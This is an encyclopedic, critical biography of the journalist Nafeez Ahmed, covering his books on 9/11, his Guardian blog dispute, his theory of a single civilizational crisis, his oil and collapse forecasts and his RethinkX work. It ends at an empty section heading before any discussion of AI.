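# Nafeez Ahmed: His Career, His Theory of Civilizational Crisis and His Writing on AI

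## Education, books and journalism

Nafeez Mosaddeq Ahmed (born 1978) is a British investigative journalist, author and systems theorist. He has written for more than twenty years about terrorism, war, energy, climate and the far right. In 2023 he turned to artificial intelligence, which he treats as one part of a larger upheaval in industrial society. His argument draws on systems theory, the study of how the parts of a whole, such as an economy or a climate, affect one another and produce behaviour that no part shows alone. He sees climate, energy, food, economic and security crises as one crisis of industrial society, which he calls the "crisis of civilization", a term from his 2010 book. He prefers this term to "polycrisis", which many writers use for several global crises that happen together and worsen one another, because he thinks that word hides their common cause.

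### Sussex and the study of colonial violence

Ahmed took a master's degree in contemporary war and peace studies at the University of Sussex, followed by a doctorate (DPhil) in international relations there in April 2009. His thesis, *The Violence of Empire*, compared the Spanish and British colonisation of the Americas and examined the processes that led to genocidal violence.

Ahmed gave a general answer to that question two years later in *Colonial Dynamics of Genocide* (2011). He argued that most theories of genocide start with a modern state driven by an extremist utopian ideology, but do not explain where the ideology and its believers came from. He went back to Raphael Lemkin, the Polish Jewish jurist who coined the word "genocide". Lemkin used it to mean the destruction of a national, religious or racial group's "foundations of life" by political, economic or cultural means as well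 as by killing, and he thought that scattered bands of settlers could commit it as well as governments. Ahmed concluded from this that social and political conflict comes first and pushes people to redraw the line between insiders and outsiders. The hardened identities then serve to justify mass violence. He applied the idea briefly to Rwanda, Yugoslavia and Indonesia, and hoped that it would improve early-warning systems.

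The article also has a weakness that recurs in his journalism. Ahmed added deaths from war, deprivation and occupation to estimate that about three million civilians died in Iraq between 1991 and 2007. He called this toll larger than some of the best-known genocides of the twentieth century. His sources include a 1992 study of Gulf War casualties and a newspaper report of an opinion poll. Each estimate may be defensible alone, but a total built from such different estimates is far less certain than it looks.

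He taught at Sussex, lectured at Brunel University, and was a visiting fellow at Anglia Ruskin University from 2015 to 2018. He also founded and directed the Institute for Policy Research and Development, a voluntary network of scholars working on security. The institute formally stopped operating in 2013.

### The books on 9/11 and the London bombings

Ahmed published his first book, *The War on Freedom* (2002), at about twenty-four, seven years before he earned his doctorate. He then published *Behind the War on Terror* (2003), *The War on Truth* (2005) and *The London Bombings* (2006), which is about the attacks of 7 July 2005, known as 7/7.

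People have argued about Ahmed's claims about 9/11 ever since he made them. Ahmed (2010) restated them in *Hitchens Has No Clothes*. He wrote that American agencies had warnings of the attacks, and that the Bush administration made political decisions that obstructed investigations which might have stopped them. He argued that it did so to protect interests tied to the Taliban and to Gulf monarchies that sponsored Islamist groups, and that these ties stemmed from Western dependence on oil. One of his main witnesses, David Schippers, a former chief investigative counsel to the House Judiciary Committee, told him that FBI agents had complained in July 2001 that Washington was blocking their inquiries into an imminent attack on lower Manhattan. Ahmed also accused George W. Bush, Dick Cheney and General Richard Myers of a "systemic dereliction of duty" on the day of the attacks. *The War on Truth*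 added that hijack exercises scheduled for the same day had confused the air defences.

The American essayist Gore Vidal drew heavily on the first book for an essay in the *Observer* in October 2002 and called it "the best and most balanced report" on the attacks. Christopher Hitchens, once Vidal's protégé, learned of the book through him. In *Vanity Fair* in February 2010, Hitchens dismissed Ahmed as "a risible individual wedded to half-baked conspiracy-mongering". The Independent's *Christopher Hitchens attacks Gore Vidal for being a 'crackpot'* reported the charge and Ahmed's answer. In *Christopher Hitchens on Gore Vidal... and Me*, Ahmed (2010) interpreted Hitchens's remarks about him as a way to attack Vidal.

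Some of the quarrel was about trivia. Hitchens called the institute a one-room sideshow in Brighton, and Ahmed replied that it was based in Marylebone, London, and had a board of twenty scholars. On the main dispute, Ahmed said that he had alleged negligence, never a plot. Where he had written "complicity", he meant it in a legal sense, the failure of someone with a duty to prevent a crime to make the effort the law requires. The distinction is real, but most people take the word to mean knowing participation, so a writer who uses it of a president and 9/11 can expect to be read as alleging a plot.

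Hitchens and Ahmed both cited Michael Bronner's 2006 *Vanity Fair* article, which reconstructed events from the air-defence tapes. Hitchens thought it refuted the 2002 book's account of the military's behaviour. Ahmed thought it confirmed the 2005 book, since Bronner reported that pilots repeatedly mistook real hijackings for part of a simulation. Ahmed has a point about the exercises, but confusion on that scale also makes it harder to blame a few senior officials for the slow response.

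Later in 2010, the Canadian journalist Jonathan Kay wrote in the *National Post* that Ahmed was among the most influential figures in the 9/11 "truth" movement, a loose network of people who suspect that the American government had a hand in the attacks. Kay's article was mainly about a graduate student who had received a $7,714 university award to pursue the theory that the government staged them. Maclean's also covered the case in *University of Lethbridge student awarded $7,714 investigate war on terror 'truth'*.

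In 2006 Ahmed wrote that he was listing anomalies and had no theory of his own to explain them. In a 2015 essay he criticized the 9/11 truth movement directly. He argued that no physical account of how the towers fell could prove an "inside job", because even proof of planted explosives would not show who planted them. He said that every theory blaming the state had its own holes, and he told supporters of these theories to admit them. He thought the evidence of breached fire codes at the World Trade Center was a better subject for investigation.

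Kay's label does not fit what Ahmed concluded, but the company Ahmed kept helps explain it. He was asking questions alongside people who had already reached darker conclusions than his. On 22 July 2005 Cynthia McKinney, a member of Congress from Georgia, held a briefing in Washington on the 9/11 Commission's report. In her opening remarks she asked why the Commission had ignored stories that several of the alleged hijackers were still alive. Ahmed gave two talks that day and submitted three essays, including one on "contradictions and anomalies in the official narrative", according to the agenda in *The 9/11 Commission Report One Year Later* (2005).

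The same briefing is the source of a standard claim in Ahmed's biography. On the *Journalism* page of his website, he writes that he "testified in US Congress". McKinney also used the word "testimony" when she put excerpts into the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (2005), which misspells his name as "Nafeez Ahmen". But one representative convened the briefing, titled "A Citizens' Response", and it was not a congressional committee hearing. Its panels included bereaved relatives, former CIA officers and authors.

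By Ahmed's account, *The War on Freedom* was one of 99 books supplied to each member of the 9/11 Commission, and the National Archives now keeps it with the Commission's materials. Middle East Eye's author page, *Nafeez Ahmed*, describes this as work that "officially contributed" to the Commission. Supplying the book meant that the commissioners could have read it, but doesn't show that it influenced their findings. Ahmed also writes that victims' relatives used the book to draw up questions for the Commission, and that his report on 7/7, which the law firm Garden Court Chambers sponsored, became mandatory reading for lawyers at the London inquest. Both claims may well be true, but they rely on his account.

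### The Guardian blog

In spring 2013 Ahmed began Earth Insight, a blog on the *Guardian*'s environment site. His brief was "the geopolitics of environmental, energy and economic crises", and he wrote about seventy posts in just over a year. One of them, on a "NASA-funded" study of social collapse, started a separate dispute.

On 9 July 2014, as Israel began a military operation in Gaza, Ahmed published the post that led to the end of the blog. He argued that the natural gas off Gaza's coast was part of the reason for the operation. He cited a policy paper written years earlier by Moshe Ya'alon, who had since become Israel's defence minister, warning that revenue from the gas would fund terrorism. In a follow-up for *The Ecologist*, Ahmed used British Foreign Office papers he had obtained under freedom of information law to show that Israeli officials saw Gaza's gas as a cheap stopgap until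 Israel's own fields began producing.

This is decent evidence that Israeli officials cared who controlled the gas, but much weaker evidence of why the army invaded that July. Ahmed later said that gas had "partly" motivated the invasion, but the headline, "IDF's Gaza assault is to control Palestinian gas, avert Israeli energy crisis", had no such qualification.

What happened next is in dispute. In *'Palestine is not an environment story'*, Ahmed recalls that James Randerson, an assistant national news editor, phoned him the next day, said the piece was "not an environment story" and closed the blog. An email ending his contract arrived within the hour. Ahmed called this censorship and a breach of contract. Under the terms he quotes, he decided what went on the blog, and the paper could end the agreement immediately only for a breach that could not be remedied. He had thirty days to fix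 any other breach. He also pointed out that three weeks earlier the editor of the environment site had read and approved his post on oil and the rise of Islamic State.

ZNetwork's *Openings in the liberal media will never be enough*, which sides with Ahmed, includes a statement from the *Guardian*. A spokesperson said that Ahmed was a freelancer who published his own posts, and that the paper ended the blog because a number of them, on a range of subjects, had strayed too far from the link between environment and geopolitics. The spokesperson called any suggestion of censorship unfounded, since all the posts were still online and Ahmed was welcome to pitch stories in the normal way.

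Ahmed also reported that other journalists, most of them unnamed, described Jonathan Freedland, the paper's executive editor for opinion, as an unofficial "gatekeeper" on Israel and Palestine. Freedland answered that he had been on holiday abroad and had never heard of Ahmed. Ahmed replied that he had never accused Freedland of ending the blog.

Ahmed has the stronger case on how the paper treated him. ZNetwork noted that the spokesperson did not mention the contract, and it is hard to see why Islamic State's oil should count as an environment story if Gaza's gas does not. His larger charge, that the paper dropped him for writing about Israel, rests on the timing and on what colleagues told him about other cases. This evidence is suggestive, but a newspaper set on burying the story would presumably have taken it down. Jonathan Cook (2014), a former *Guardian* journalist who sympathised with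 Ahmed, thought Ahmed's trouble began with his freedom to post with minimal interference from cautious editors. That is consistent with either account, since a blogger with so little editing could stray from his brief or cover a subject that an editor would have blocked.

### INSURGE intelligence and the Google series

Ahmed then became a weekly columnist for Middle East Eye, a London news site founded by David Hearst, another former *Guardian* journalist. He wrote there about Western policy in the region until 2017. In a widely shared column of April 2015, he argued that Western wars had killed four million Muslims since 1990. As with Iraq in 2011, he reached this total by adding deaths from sanctions and deprivation to deaths from fighting.

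The *Guardian* affair also led Ahmed to start his own venture. He ended his account of the affair by asking readers for money, and from 2015 he ran INSURGE intelligence, an investigative site funded by small subscriptions through the crowdfunding service Patreon. He counts well over a hundred long investigations there and says he was the first journalist to fund a venture through Patreon.

The first major investigation, in January 2015, was a two-part series on Google and American intelligence, "How the CIA made Google" and "Why Google made the NSA". In *When Google met the Pentagon*, Ahmed (2015) reports that in the 1990s the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, set up a research programme called Massive Digital Data Systems. Ahmed interviewed Bhavani Thuraisingham, the computer scientist who had managed it. She told him that she and a CIA colleague,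 Rick Steinheiser, met Sergey Brin every three months between 1996 and 1998, while Brin was at Stanford developing the search engine that became Google, and that Brin briefed them on his progress. Ahmed then found a paper co-written by Brin that acknowledges money from the programme for the research behind PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages.

He also asked Google about the matter, and the company said that Brin had received no funding from "US Intelligence bodies". Ahmed says the money passed through a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, which would make the denial technically correct but, in his view, "disingenuous". He asked Google's head of corporate public relations whether the company denied the funding or the meetings, but got no reply.

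The work is careful up to this point. An interview and a published acknowledgement both support the finding that intelligence agencies paid for part of Brin's research and monitored it, but they don't establish that the agencies steered it or that Google would not exist without them. Ahmed describes the sum as "a modest amount of seed-funding", attributes much of the story to Brin being in the right place at the right time, and denies any grand conspiracy. His account is difficult to reconcile with the claim in a headline that the CIA made Google.

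The second half of the series makes a larger claim, about the Highlands Forum. The office of the US defence secretary sponsors this network, which brings together contractors, investors, officials and technology executives. Ahmed found senior Google executives among its members or delegates, and he credits the Forum with "virtually writing" the doctrines that led the Pentagon to mass surveillance. Showing that the meetings produced a doctrine would require drafts, minutes or participants who said so, but in his summary of the series Ahmed offers only attendance and shared outlook.

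The series had a mixed reception. A writer at the technology site Gigaom called it interesting "if extremely dense". Ryan Singel, formerly of *Wired*, called it "awful journalism" and scoffed at its description of the Forum as secret when journalists had attended it. Ahmed reports both comments and dismisses Singel's. Singel's objection deserved a better answer, because much of the series' drama depends on the Forum being a "shadow network".

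### Vice, Byline Times and *Alt Reich*

By the end of 2014 Ahmed also had a column at Motherboard, Vice's science and technology site. His author page at openDemocracy, *Nafeez Ahmed*, gives his subject at Motherboard as "global system transformation", while his page at The Correspondent, also titled *Nafeez Ahmed*, gives it as the "Crisis of Civilization". In a typical story, from October 2019, he reported on a US Army War College study of climate change under a headline warning that the American military could collapse within twenty years.

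Ahmed says he was a special investigations reporter for Byline Times, a British newspaper and website, from 2019 to 2023, though some profiles still list him in the post. He covered the pandemic, climate, the state of British and American democracy, and white nationalism on both sides of the Atlantic. In October 2020 he reported that climate science deniers had sponsored the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter in favour of letting Covid-19 spread among people at low risk. Ahmed writes that a Labour peer, Lord Faulkner, cited the story in Parliament and obtained an assurance from the health minister that the government would not follow such a strategy. He also credits his reporting with helping to bring about a 2022 court ruling against the government's discharge of untested patients into care homes. The citation in Parliament is easy to verify, but his page offers no way to tell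 how much his reporting contributed to the ruling.

His awards are better documented. Project Censored, an American group that highlights stories it believes the mainstream press has neglected, honoured two of his *Guardian* articles, one on food crises and civil unrest and one on energy and the conflict in Ukraine. The *Evening Standard* included him in its list of London's thousand most influential people in 2014 and 2015. The columnist Peter Oborne, writing in the *British Journalism Review* in 2018, called him "one of the most courageous and interesting investigative reporters of our time".

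Ahmed continued his work on white nationalism in *Alt Reich: The Network War to Destroy the West from Within*, which Byline Books launched in January 2025. According to the publisher's description, Byline Times' *Alt Reich*, a network of American, British and European extremists has drawn for a century on Nazi eugenics, the doctrine that governments should breed some human groups and suppress others. In this account, the network now presents itself as a defender of freedom but wants to replace Western democracies with a "techno-authoritarian order" that would protect elites through the polycrisis. In *The Old Empire fights back*, an article about the book, Ahmed cites the US Republican Party and the British Conservative Party as examples of the extent of the network's influence. The book's link between extremism and crisis recalls his work on genocide, in which hard group identities also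 grow out of social conflict.

The causal claim again calls for caution. Pressat (2025), which carried the launch announcement, describes Donald Trump's attacks on diversity programmes and civil rights as "a direct result" of this network's hidden influence. A patient reporter can trace money and personal connections, and this is what Ahmed does best. But to judge whether Trump would have done the same without the network, one would have to weigh its influence against other explanations, such as wages, immigration or distrust of government.

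Reviewers on the left liked the book. Socialist Standard's *An Alternative Reich?* (2025) called Ahmed "a good researcher" for tracing what relatively few multi-billionaires had set up. Brad Onishi, host of Straight White American Jesus, an American podcast critical of the religious right, found it "insightful, startling, and disruptive" in the episode *Alt Reich*. The first edition sold out, according to Byline Times, and an updated one has replaced it.

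## One crisis, not many: his model of how societies break down

### The 2010 argument

Ahmed set out his theory of a single crisis in *A User's Guide to the Crisis of Civilization* (2010). The book covers climate, energy, food, the economy, terrorism and militarisation. He uses "militarisation" to mean governments' tendency to meet social problems with surveillance and force.

Ahmed's argument is mostly about the links between these areas. Industrial farming runs on oil and gas, so expensive oil makes food expensive, and a hotter climate also damages harvests. Dependence on Middle Eastern oil draws Western armies into the region, which helps militant groups recruit, and governments respond with more surveillance and more intervention. Ahmed also traces the 2008 financial crash partly to oil. In his account, conventional production stopped growing around 2005, prices rose, inflation followed,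 and households fell behind on their mortgages. Oil prices had been rising for years before the crash, so they may well have contributed, but American mortgage defaults were already rising in 2006, and reckless lending alone explains much of that increase.

The common cause, in his view, is an economy that has to keep growing. Firms must expand to survive competition, and expansion uses more energy and materials, which depletes the best fuels and heats the climate. In *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*, Ahmed looks back on the book and quotes its claim that the crises are "integral to the ideology, structure and logic of the global political economy". He concludes that piecemeal reform fails because easing one crisis can worsen another. A government that drills for more oil to end a shortage worsens climate change, and one that borrows to end a slump finances more resource use. He argues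 that only a "drastic reconfiguration of the system itself" would be enough.

Ahmed's argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and did so without rebuilding the world economy. Ahmed could fairly answer that fossil fuels are far more central to the economy than those chemicals were. That is a good reason to expect replacing them to be much harder, but he needs to show that it is impossible under the present system.

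In a review on Resilience, the energy analyst Jeff Vail welcomed the book because, he argued, past civilizations fell to "a system of crises", while most writers on collapse focus on one. Robert Drury King, a systems scholar, admired Ahmed's range in the *Marx & Philosophy Review of Books* but questioned whether "a clear and feasible notion of systematicity" carried over to the remedies. This objection is serious because Ahmed's diagnosis is that a fix in one area causes damage in another, so his own proposals need the same test. If, as he believes, growth keeps firms solvent and lets states service their debts, ending it would set off feedbacks too.

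### The "NASA-funded" collapse study

In March 2014 Ahmed reported on his *Guardian* blog a study that modeled a similar idea mathematically. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) adapts the predator–prey model that ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits, with people as the predator and nature as the prey. Four equations track the numbers of Commoners and Elites and the stocks of Nature and Wealth. Nature changes at the rate γy(λ − y) − δxy, where y is the stock of nature, λ is its ceiling, x is the number of Commoners, and γ and δ set the speeds of regrowth and depletion. Whatever the Commoners extract becomes Wealth. Elites produce nothing, but each can consume many times as much as a Commoner. When Wealth runs short, death rates rise, first among Commoners.

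Depending on the starting values, the simulated society either stabilizes or collapses in one of two ways. If Elites take too much, the Commoners starve even though nature is recovering. If the society extracts resources too fast, it exhausts nature and both groups collapse. Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that either inequality or ecological strain alone can cause collapse, and that a society can avoid it by depleting nature sustainably and sharing resources fairly. They did not fit the equations to the modern world economy, so the model can't predict when that economy might collapse.

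Ahmed (2014) nevertheless began his article by saying that the study had "highlighted the prospect that global industrial civilisation could collapse in coming decades". The headline called the study "Nasa-funded". In *NASA predicts global collapse*, Raeburn called the article "a temperate summary" but reported that people shared it nearly 125,000 times on Facebook and that other outlets turned it into a prediction by NASA.

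The American science blogger Keith Kloor objected in *About that Popular Guardian Story on the Collapse of Industrial Civilization* that Ahmed had quoted no independent expert and had not interviewed the researchers. When people on Twitter pressed Ahmed about rebuttals, he answered, "I'm just the reporter- ask the study authors." Kloor also accused him of playing up a "marginal" NASA connection to attract clicks. NASA stated that it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the paper and did not endorse its conclusions.

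Ahmed replied in the Guardian article *Did Nasa fund 'civilisation collapse' study, or not?* (2014) that the paper itself acknowledged a NASA grant. The research centre where Safa Motesharrei had done the work confirmed that he had received "minor support" from NASA for a different model and had spent some of it on HANDY. The word "marginal" is close to that description. Ahmed was right that NASA money had gone into the study, but wrong that Kloor had denied any connection to NASA. An amended version of Ahmed's article calls the study "partly-sponsored".

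They also disagreed about the science. In Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*, Kloor consulted outside experts, including the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, a leading scholar of collapse, who thought the model misunderstood how civilizations rise and fall. Ahmed cited a team led by Rodrigo Castro at ETH Zurich, who valued HANDY as the first model of its kind to include inequality but also called it "a very strong simplification", useful for thought experiments. That seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than a warning about the coming decades.

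Ahmed accepted some of this. In *The "Nasa collapse study" controversy* (2014), he lists "Be specific, be clear" among his lessons, along with a warning to himself about getting carried away when a story spreads. He still defended the study's scholarly importance and news value.

### Scarce energy and political violence

In *Failing States, Collapsing Systems* (2017), Ahmed wanted a theory that would connect the findings of separate fields, rather than another statistical model. The theory has two parts. Earth system disruption (ESD) is environmental and resource stress, such as drought or the exhaustion of cheap oil. Human system destabilisation (HSD) is the social and political breakdown that this stress contributes to.

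The process starts when a drought cuts harvests or an ageing oilfield cuts export earnings. The state then has less to spend on subsidies and services, and people protest or take up arms. Officials see a security threat, so they send in police and soldiers, call on foreign allies, or try to restore the state's income by extracting more fuel. These responses don't end the drought or restore the oilfield, and they use up money that could have gone into adapting. The extra fuel also adds to emissions. The stress grows, and the next round of unrest is worse. Ahmed thinks poor information keeps the cycle going, because journalists and officials see only the riot or the militant group and treat that as the problem.

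His account of Egypt describes such a loop in detail. Oil production there peaked in 1993, and by 2010 the country was consuming more than it produced. After the 2011 uprising, energy shortages led the government to ration electricity. Factories lost output, exports fell, and the government had less foreign currency to pay energy companies, which then produced less gas. Economists could measure each of these links. Ahmed is less convincing when he writes that it is "no coincidence" that President Hosni Mubarak fell the year after consumption overtook production. Tunisia's president fell the month before Mubarak, and the example of that revolution explains the timing at least as well.

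He sees a long decline in energy return on investment (EROI) behind the individual cases. EROI is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. Ahmed (2017) explains in *BOOK ANNOUNCEMENT* that the concept comes from Charles Hall, who edited the series in which the book appeared. The share of output that goes back into getting energy is 1 divided by the EROI. If the EROI falls from 20:1 to 5:1, that share rises from 5% to 20%, leaving 80% for everything else.

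| EROI | Share of output spent on getting energy | Output needed to leave 100 units for society |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 1 | 3% | 103 |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 105 |
| 15 to 1 | 7% | 107 |
| 5 to 1 | 20% | 125 |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 200 |

Ahmed reports that the world average ratio fell from 35 to 15 between 1960 and 1980. That drop raised the share of energy output used to get energy only from about 3% to about 7%. Losses become serious at low ratios, so the ratios of newer fuels matter a lot. Ahmed cites an average of 4 for tar sands and a range of 1.5 to 4 for shale, though he thinks that range is probably too low for shale gas.

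He is also inconsistent about when EROI began to decline. He puts its peak in the 1960s when he compares it with slowing economic growth, but in 1999 when he compares it with rising political violence. He warns against reading too much into the second comparison, but having two peaks decades apart to choose from makes it easier to find a trend that matches.

### Syria

Ahmed's best-known example is Syria. Its oil production peaked in 1996 at just under 610,000 barrels a day and had fallen to about 385,000 by 2010. (He calls this a drop of "nearly half", but it is 37%.) As oil income shrank, the government cut fuel subsidies in May 2008, and the price of petrol tripled overnight. A drought that began in 2006 or 2007 and lasted until 2010 ruined successive harvests and drove hundreds of thousands of people from the land into cities. Many were Sunni Muslims moving into places long dominated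 by Alawites, the minority to which President Bashar al-Assad belonged. World wheat prices then doubled between 2010 and 2011. By then Syria depended on imported grain and could no longer afford to shield people from the cost. Protests began in 2011, Assad's forces fired on them, and the uprising became a war.

For the role of climate, Ahmed relies on a 2015 paper by Colin Kelley and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They called the drought the worst in the instrumental record and estimated that human influence had made a drought that severe two to three times more likely. Other researchers have disputed nearly every step of the argument linking climate change to the war. In a 2017 review in *Political Geography*, Jan Selby, then at the University of Sussex, and three co-authors found no clear evidence that man-made climate change had contributed to the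 drought. They also argued that far fewer people had migrated because of the drought than others had claimed, and found no solid evidence that these migrants had helped to start the war. Kelley's team replied in the same journal that climate was one of several contributing factors.

This weakens Ahmed's account less than it would a purely climatic one, because Syria's oil income was falling whatever the reason for the drought. He also gives weight to Assad's repression and to market reforms that enriched his allies. But he goes too far when he writes that food prices "triggered the protests". In Dara'a, the southern town where the uprising took hold, people came out after the security services had detained and tortured teenagers over anti-government graffiti. Drought and poverty may explain why so many people joined the protests, but not why the state tortured the teenagers or then shot at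 the crowds.

### The forecasts

From Syria and Yemen, Ahmed derived a rule that a state fails roughly fifteen years after its conventional oil production peaks, if water and food shortages arrive at the same time. Syria fits exactly, and Yemen, where production peaked around 2001 and which was at war by 2015, comes close. But he took the rule from countries that had already collapsed, and other countries in the same book don't fit it. Iraq lost much of its territory to Islamic State in 2014, about a decade before the date he gives for its peak. Denmark's production peaked in 2004, and the country was stable in 2019. Ahmed would say that rich countries can buy energy elsewhere and have not yet faced severe shortages of food or water. If so, wealth and good government decide whether a state survives the loss of its oil, and the date of the peak is of little use for predicting collapse.

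Ahmed applied the same reasoning to Saudi Arabia. He wrote that if forecasts of oil depletion were even roughly accurate, "by 2030 the country will simply not exist as we know it". He expected state failure to begin within twenty years at most. In 2016 he calculated that the kingdom's financial reserves could fall to $200 billion by late 2018, but they were about $500 billion at that point. He also cited a prediction by the bank Citigroup that Saudi Arabia's net oil exports would reach zero within fifteen years. By his own account, exports had fallen by 1.4% a year over the previous decade, and at that rate the kingdom would still have about 81% of its exports after fifteen years. In 2024 it exported around six million barrels of crude a day.

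His forecasts for North America were less accurate. He wrote that Mexico's capacity to export oil would become "negligible" by 2020, but Mexico exported about 1.1 million barrels a day that year. For the continent as a whole, he rejected the US Energy Information Administration's forecast of growth in favour of a model by the physicist Michael Dittmar. Dittmar expected crude production to fall from 14.7 million barrels a day in 2014 to about 13 million in 2020 and 10 million in 2030. Production was about 17 million in 2020, despite the pandemic, and by 2025 the United States alone was producing about 13.6 million.

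The figures for American oil don't support Ahmed's defence that rising production can hide a fall in net energy. He puts the EROI of US oil and gas at about 11. US crude production grew by more than half between 2014 and 2025, so the ratio would have had to drop below 2.5 for the country to end up with less net energy from its oil. Ahmed presented his forecasts as what would happen under business as usual, but he can't defend them by saying the world changed course, because drilling more shale was business as usual and he expected it to fail.

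He was more accurate about conventional oil. The International Energy Agency reported in 2018 that conventional crude production had peaked in 2008, which roughly matches the plateau he described. But he wrongly assumed that shale could not make up the difference for long.

It is too early to judge Ahmed's largest forecasts. He thought unrest in India and China would probably "undermine state territorial integrity before 2030" if both countries kept pursuing growth. He expected Europe and North America to show the first symptoms of state failure after 2030.

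## From resource limits to technological change: RethinkX and the planetary phase shift

Ahmed's interest in abundance began earlier than it might seem. In his 2010 book, he expected that before the end of the century industrial civilization "as we know it" would end and a post-carbon society would arrive. In 2014, three years before *Failing States, Collapsing Systems*, he wrote in Vice about forecasts by Tony Seba, an entrepreneur who lectured at Stanford University, under a headline saying that solar power could "slay the fossil fuel empire" by 2030.

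His ideas about EROI are compatible with both views. The energy return on oil falls as the best fields run out, but manufacturers get better at making solar panels as they make more of them. Someone who thinks fossil fuels are running down can therefore expect energy to become plentiful if solar and wind grow fast enough.

By 2021 Ahmed was working for RethinkX, a think tank that Seba had founded with the investor James Arbib to forecast how quickly new technologies replace old ones. *Rethinking Climate Change* (Arbib, Dorr and Seba, 2021) credits him as "editor", and Ahmed says he oversaw the report as research editor. He describes a second RethinkX report, on Germany's energy, as his own, while the Club of Rome's member page, *Ahmed, Nafeez*, calls him a co-author. Project Syndicate, which published an article of his in August 2022, lists him as RethinkX's Director of Global Research Communications.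 None of these sources calls him a fellow, and the 2021 report gives the title "research fellow" to another contributor, Bradd Libby.

Arbib and colleagues argued that eight existing technologies could eliminate more than 90% of net greenhouse gas emissions by 2035, and that markets "can and must play the dominant role". This was surprising from an editor who had blamed the crisis on an economy that has to keep growing. In Vice's *How the economy has to radically transform to end fossil fuels*, Ahmed reconciled the two views. He thought that competition would bankrupt the old industries anyway, but that they could last long enough to cause dangerous warming unless governments ended subsidies, broke up energy monopolies and gave people the right to trade their own electricity. Global emissions reached a new high in 2024, so the world is much closer to that outcome than to the one RethinkX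 recommended.

Ahmed used the report again in *The Clean Energy Transformation* (2022), a paper for the Club of Rome, the network that commissioned *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. He is a full member of the club and joined the economics commission of its Earth4All project. He is also a Distinguished Fellow of the Schumacher Institute for Sustainable Systems. His Vice column, System Shift, is easy to confuse with System Shift Lab, a London consultancy he founded later.

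### Seba's method

Seba starts with a cost curve, which shows how a technology's cost falls over time. If the cost falls by the same share *r* every year, a technology that costs *C* today will cost *C*(1 − *r*)^*t* after *t* years. At 20% a year, the cost halves in about three years and drops to a tenth in about ten.

He then expects sales to follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the market fills. The standard formula for market share is 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), where *m* is the year the share reaches half and *k* sets the speed. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*k* years. As customers leave, the old industry has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales, so its prices rise and it loses more customers. The new industry's rising share and the old industry's falling share form an X when plotted together.

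The method also includes a rule of thumb. In *The End of Scarcity?*, Ahmed explains that a new technology wipes out the old one surprisingly quickly once it is about ten times cheaper. His example is the printing press. Gutenberg's first paper Bibles cost a tenth as much as a manuscript, and within decades printed books had made manuscripts obsolete.

Ahmed supports the method with a 2013 Santa Fe Institute study that found regular cost declines across 62 technologies. The study is good evidence that costs often fall predictably, but it doesn't test the tenfold rule, and technologies that failed early rarely leave the long price records that such a study needs. The measured speed of adoption also depends on the starting date. In Vice, Ahmed says that cars, smartphones and digital cameras reached mass adoption within as little as 10 to 15 years of their invention. But a Kodak engineer built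 a digital camera in 1975, and digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until the 2000s, so a forecaster in 1980 who correctly expected an S-curve could still have been wrong about its timing by twenty years.

Drawing on physics, Ahmed also claims that a technology that becomes ten times cheaper becomes about ten times more energy-efficient, and that price competition therefore continues biological evolution. Solar panels are a counterexample. Their price fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, but they did not become ten times better at converting sunlight, nor did the energy needed to make them fall to a tenth. Prices also reflect wages, interest rates, subsidies and the scale of factories.

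### A forecast about milk

Precision fermentation is a way to make animal proteins without animals. Engineers put the DNA for a milk protein into yeast or another microbe, which then produces the protein in a tank while feeding on sugar. Tubb and Seba (2019), in *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020-2030*, predicted that this would bankrupt American dairy farming by 2030 and shrink the market for its products by almost 90%. Protein makes up only 3.3% of a bottle of milk, and they argued that the industry would start to collapse once cheaper proteins replaced that part, even if shoppers did not give up milk.

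The prediction relied on costs continuing to fall. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *By 2030 the US dairy and cattle industry will have collapsed* (2019), the cost had fallen from $1 million per kilogram in 2000 to about $100, and RethinkX expected it to reach $10 by 2023–25. In 2021 Ahmed wrote that it had already fallen to $15 and could reach $1 by 2030.

| Period | Cost per kilogram | Average fall per year |
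|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | $1,000,000 to $100 | 38% |
| 2019 to 2025 (forecast) | $100 to $10 | 32% |
| 2021 to 2030 (Ahmed's update) | $15 to $1 | 26% |

The causes of the early decline may not continue, so these rates may not be cautious even though each is slower than the one before. RethinkX attributes the early decline to cheaper precision biology, the tools for designing microbes. Once a company has a good microbe, it still has to pay for steel tanks, sugar, electricity and purification. Roland Berger's *The promise of precision fermentation* estimates that costs fall as tanks get bigger but become fairly stable from 300 cubic metres. Beyond that size, bigger tanks will not keep costs falling by a third every year, and most of the improvement has to come from getting more protein out of each litre.

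Producers rarely publish their costs, which makes the $10 forecast hard to check exactly. McKinsey's *Ingredients for the future* reports that most makers of new protein ingredients have costs about ten times those of traditional protein, which costs $2 to $15 per kilogram. That puts the new ingredients at roughly $20 to $150 per kilogram. A few producers may do better, but the typical one has not reached $10. Tubb and Seba had expected fermented protein to match the cost of animal protein by 2023 at the latest. McKinsey thinks fermented proteins could supply about 4% of the world's protein by 2050.

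American milk production has grown in the meantime, from about 218 billion pounds in 2019 to about 226 billion in 2024, and it rose again in 2025. To meet the forecast, production would have to fall by more than a third every year from 2025 to 2030. The number of American cattle has fallen by almost a tenth since 2019, but much of that decline was due to drought and high costs. Beef prices also rose to record levels, whereas cheap substitutes would have pushed them down.

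Tubb and Seba warned that their cost curves were a "first pass" based on limited data, and that the timing might shift by "a handful of years". This caveat is fair for a young industry, but hard to reconcile with their claim that the disruption was inevitable. Ahmed has become more careful about the date, writing in 2024 that adoption could grow exponentially into the 2030s if there were no barriers. He thinks the main barrier is expensive fossil energy, whereas McKinsey and Roland Berger emphasise the scale of production.

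### The planetary phase shift

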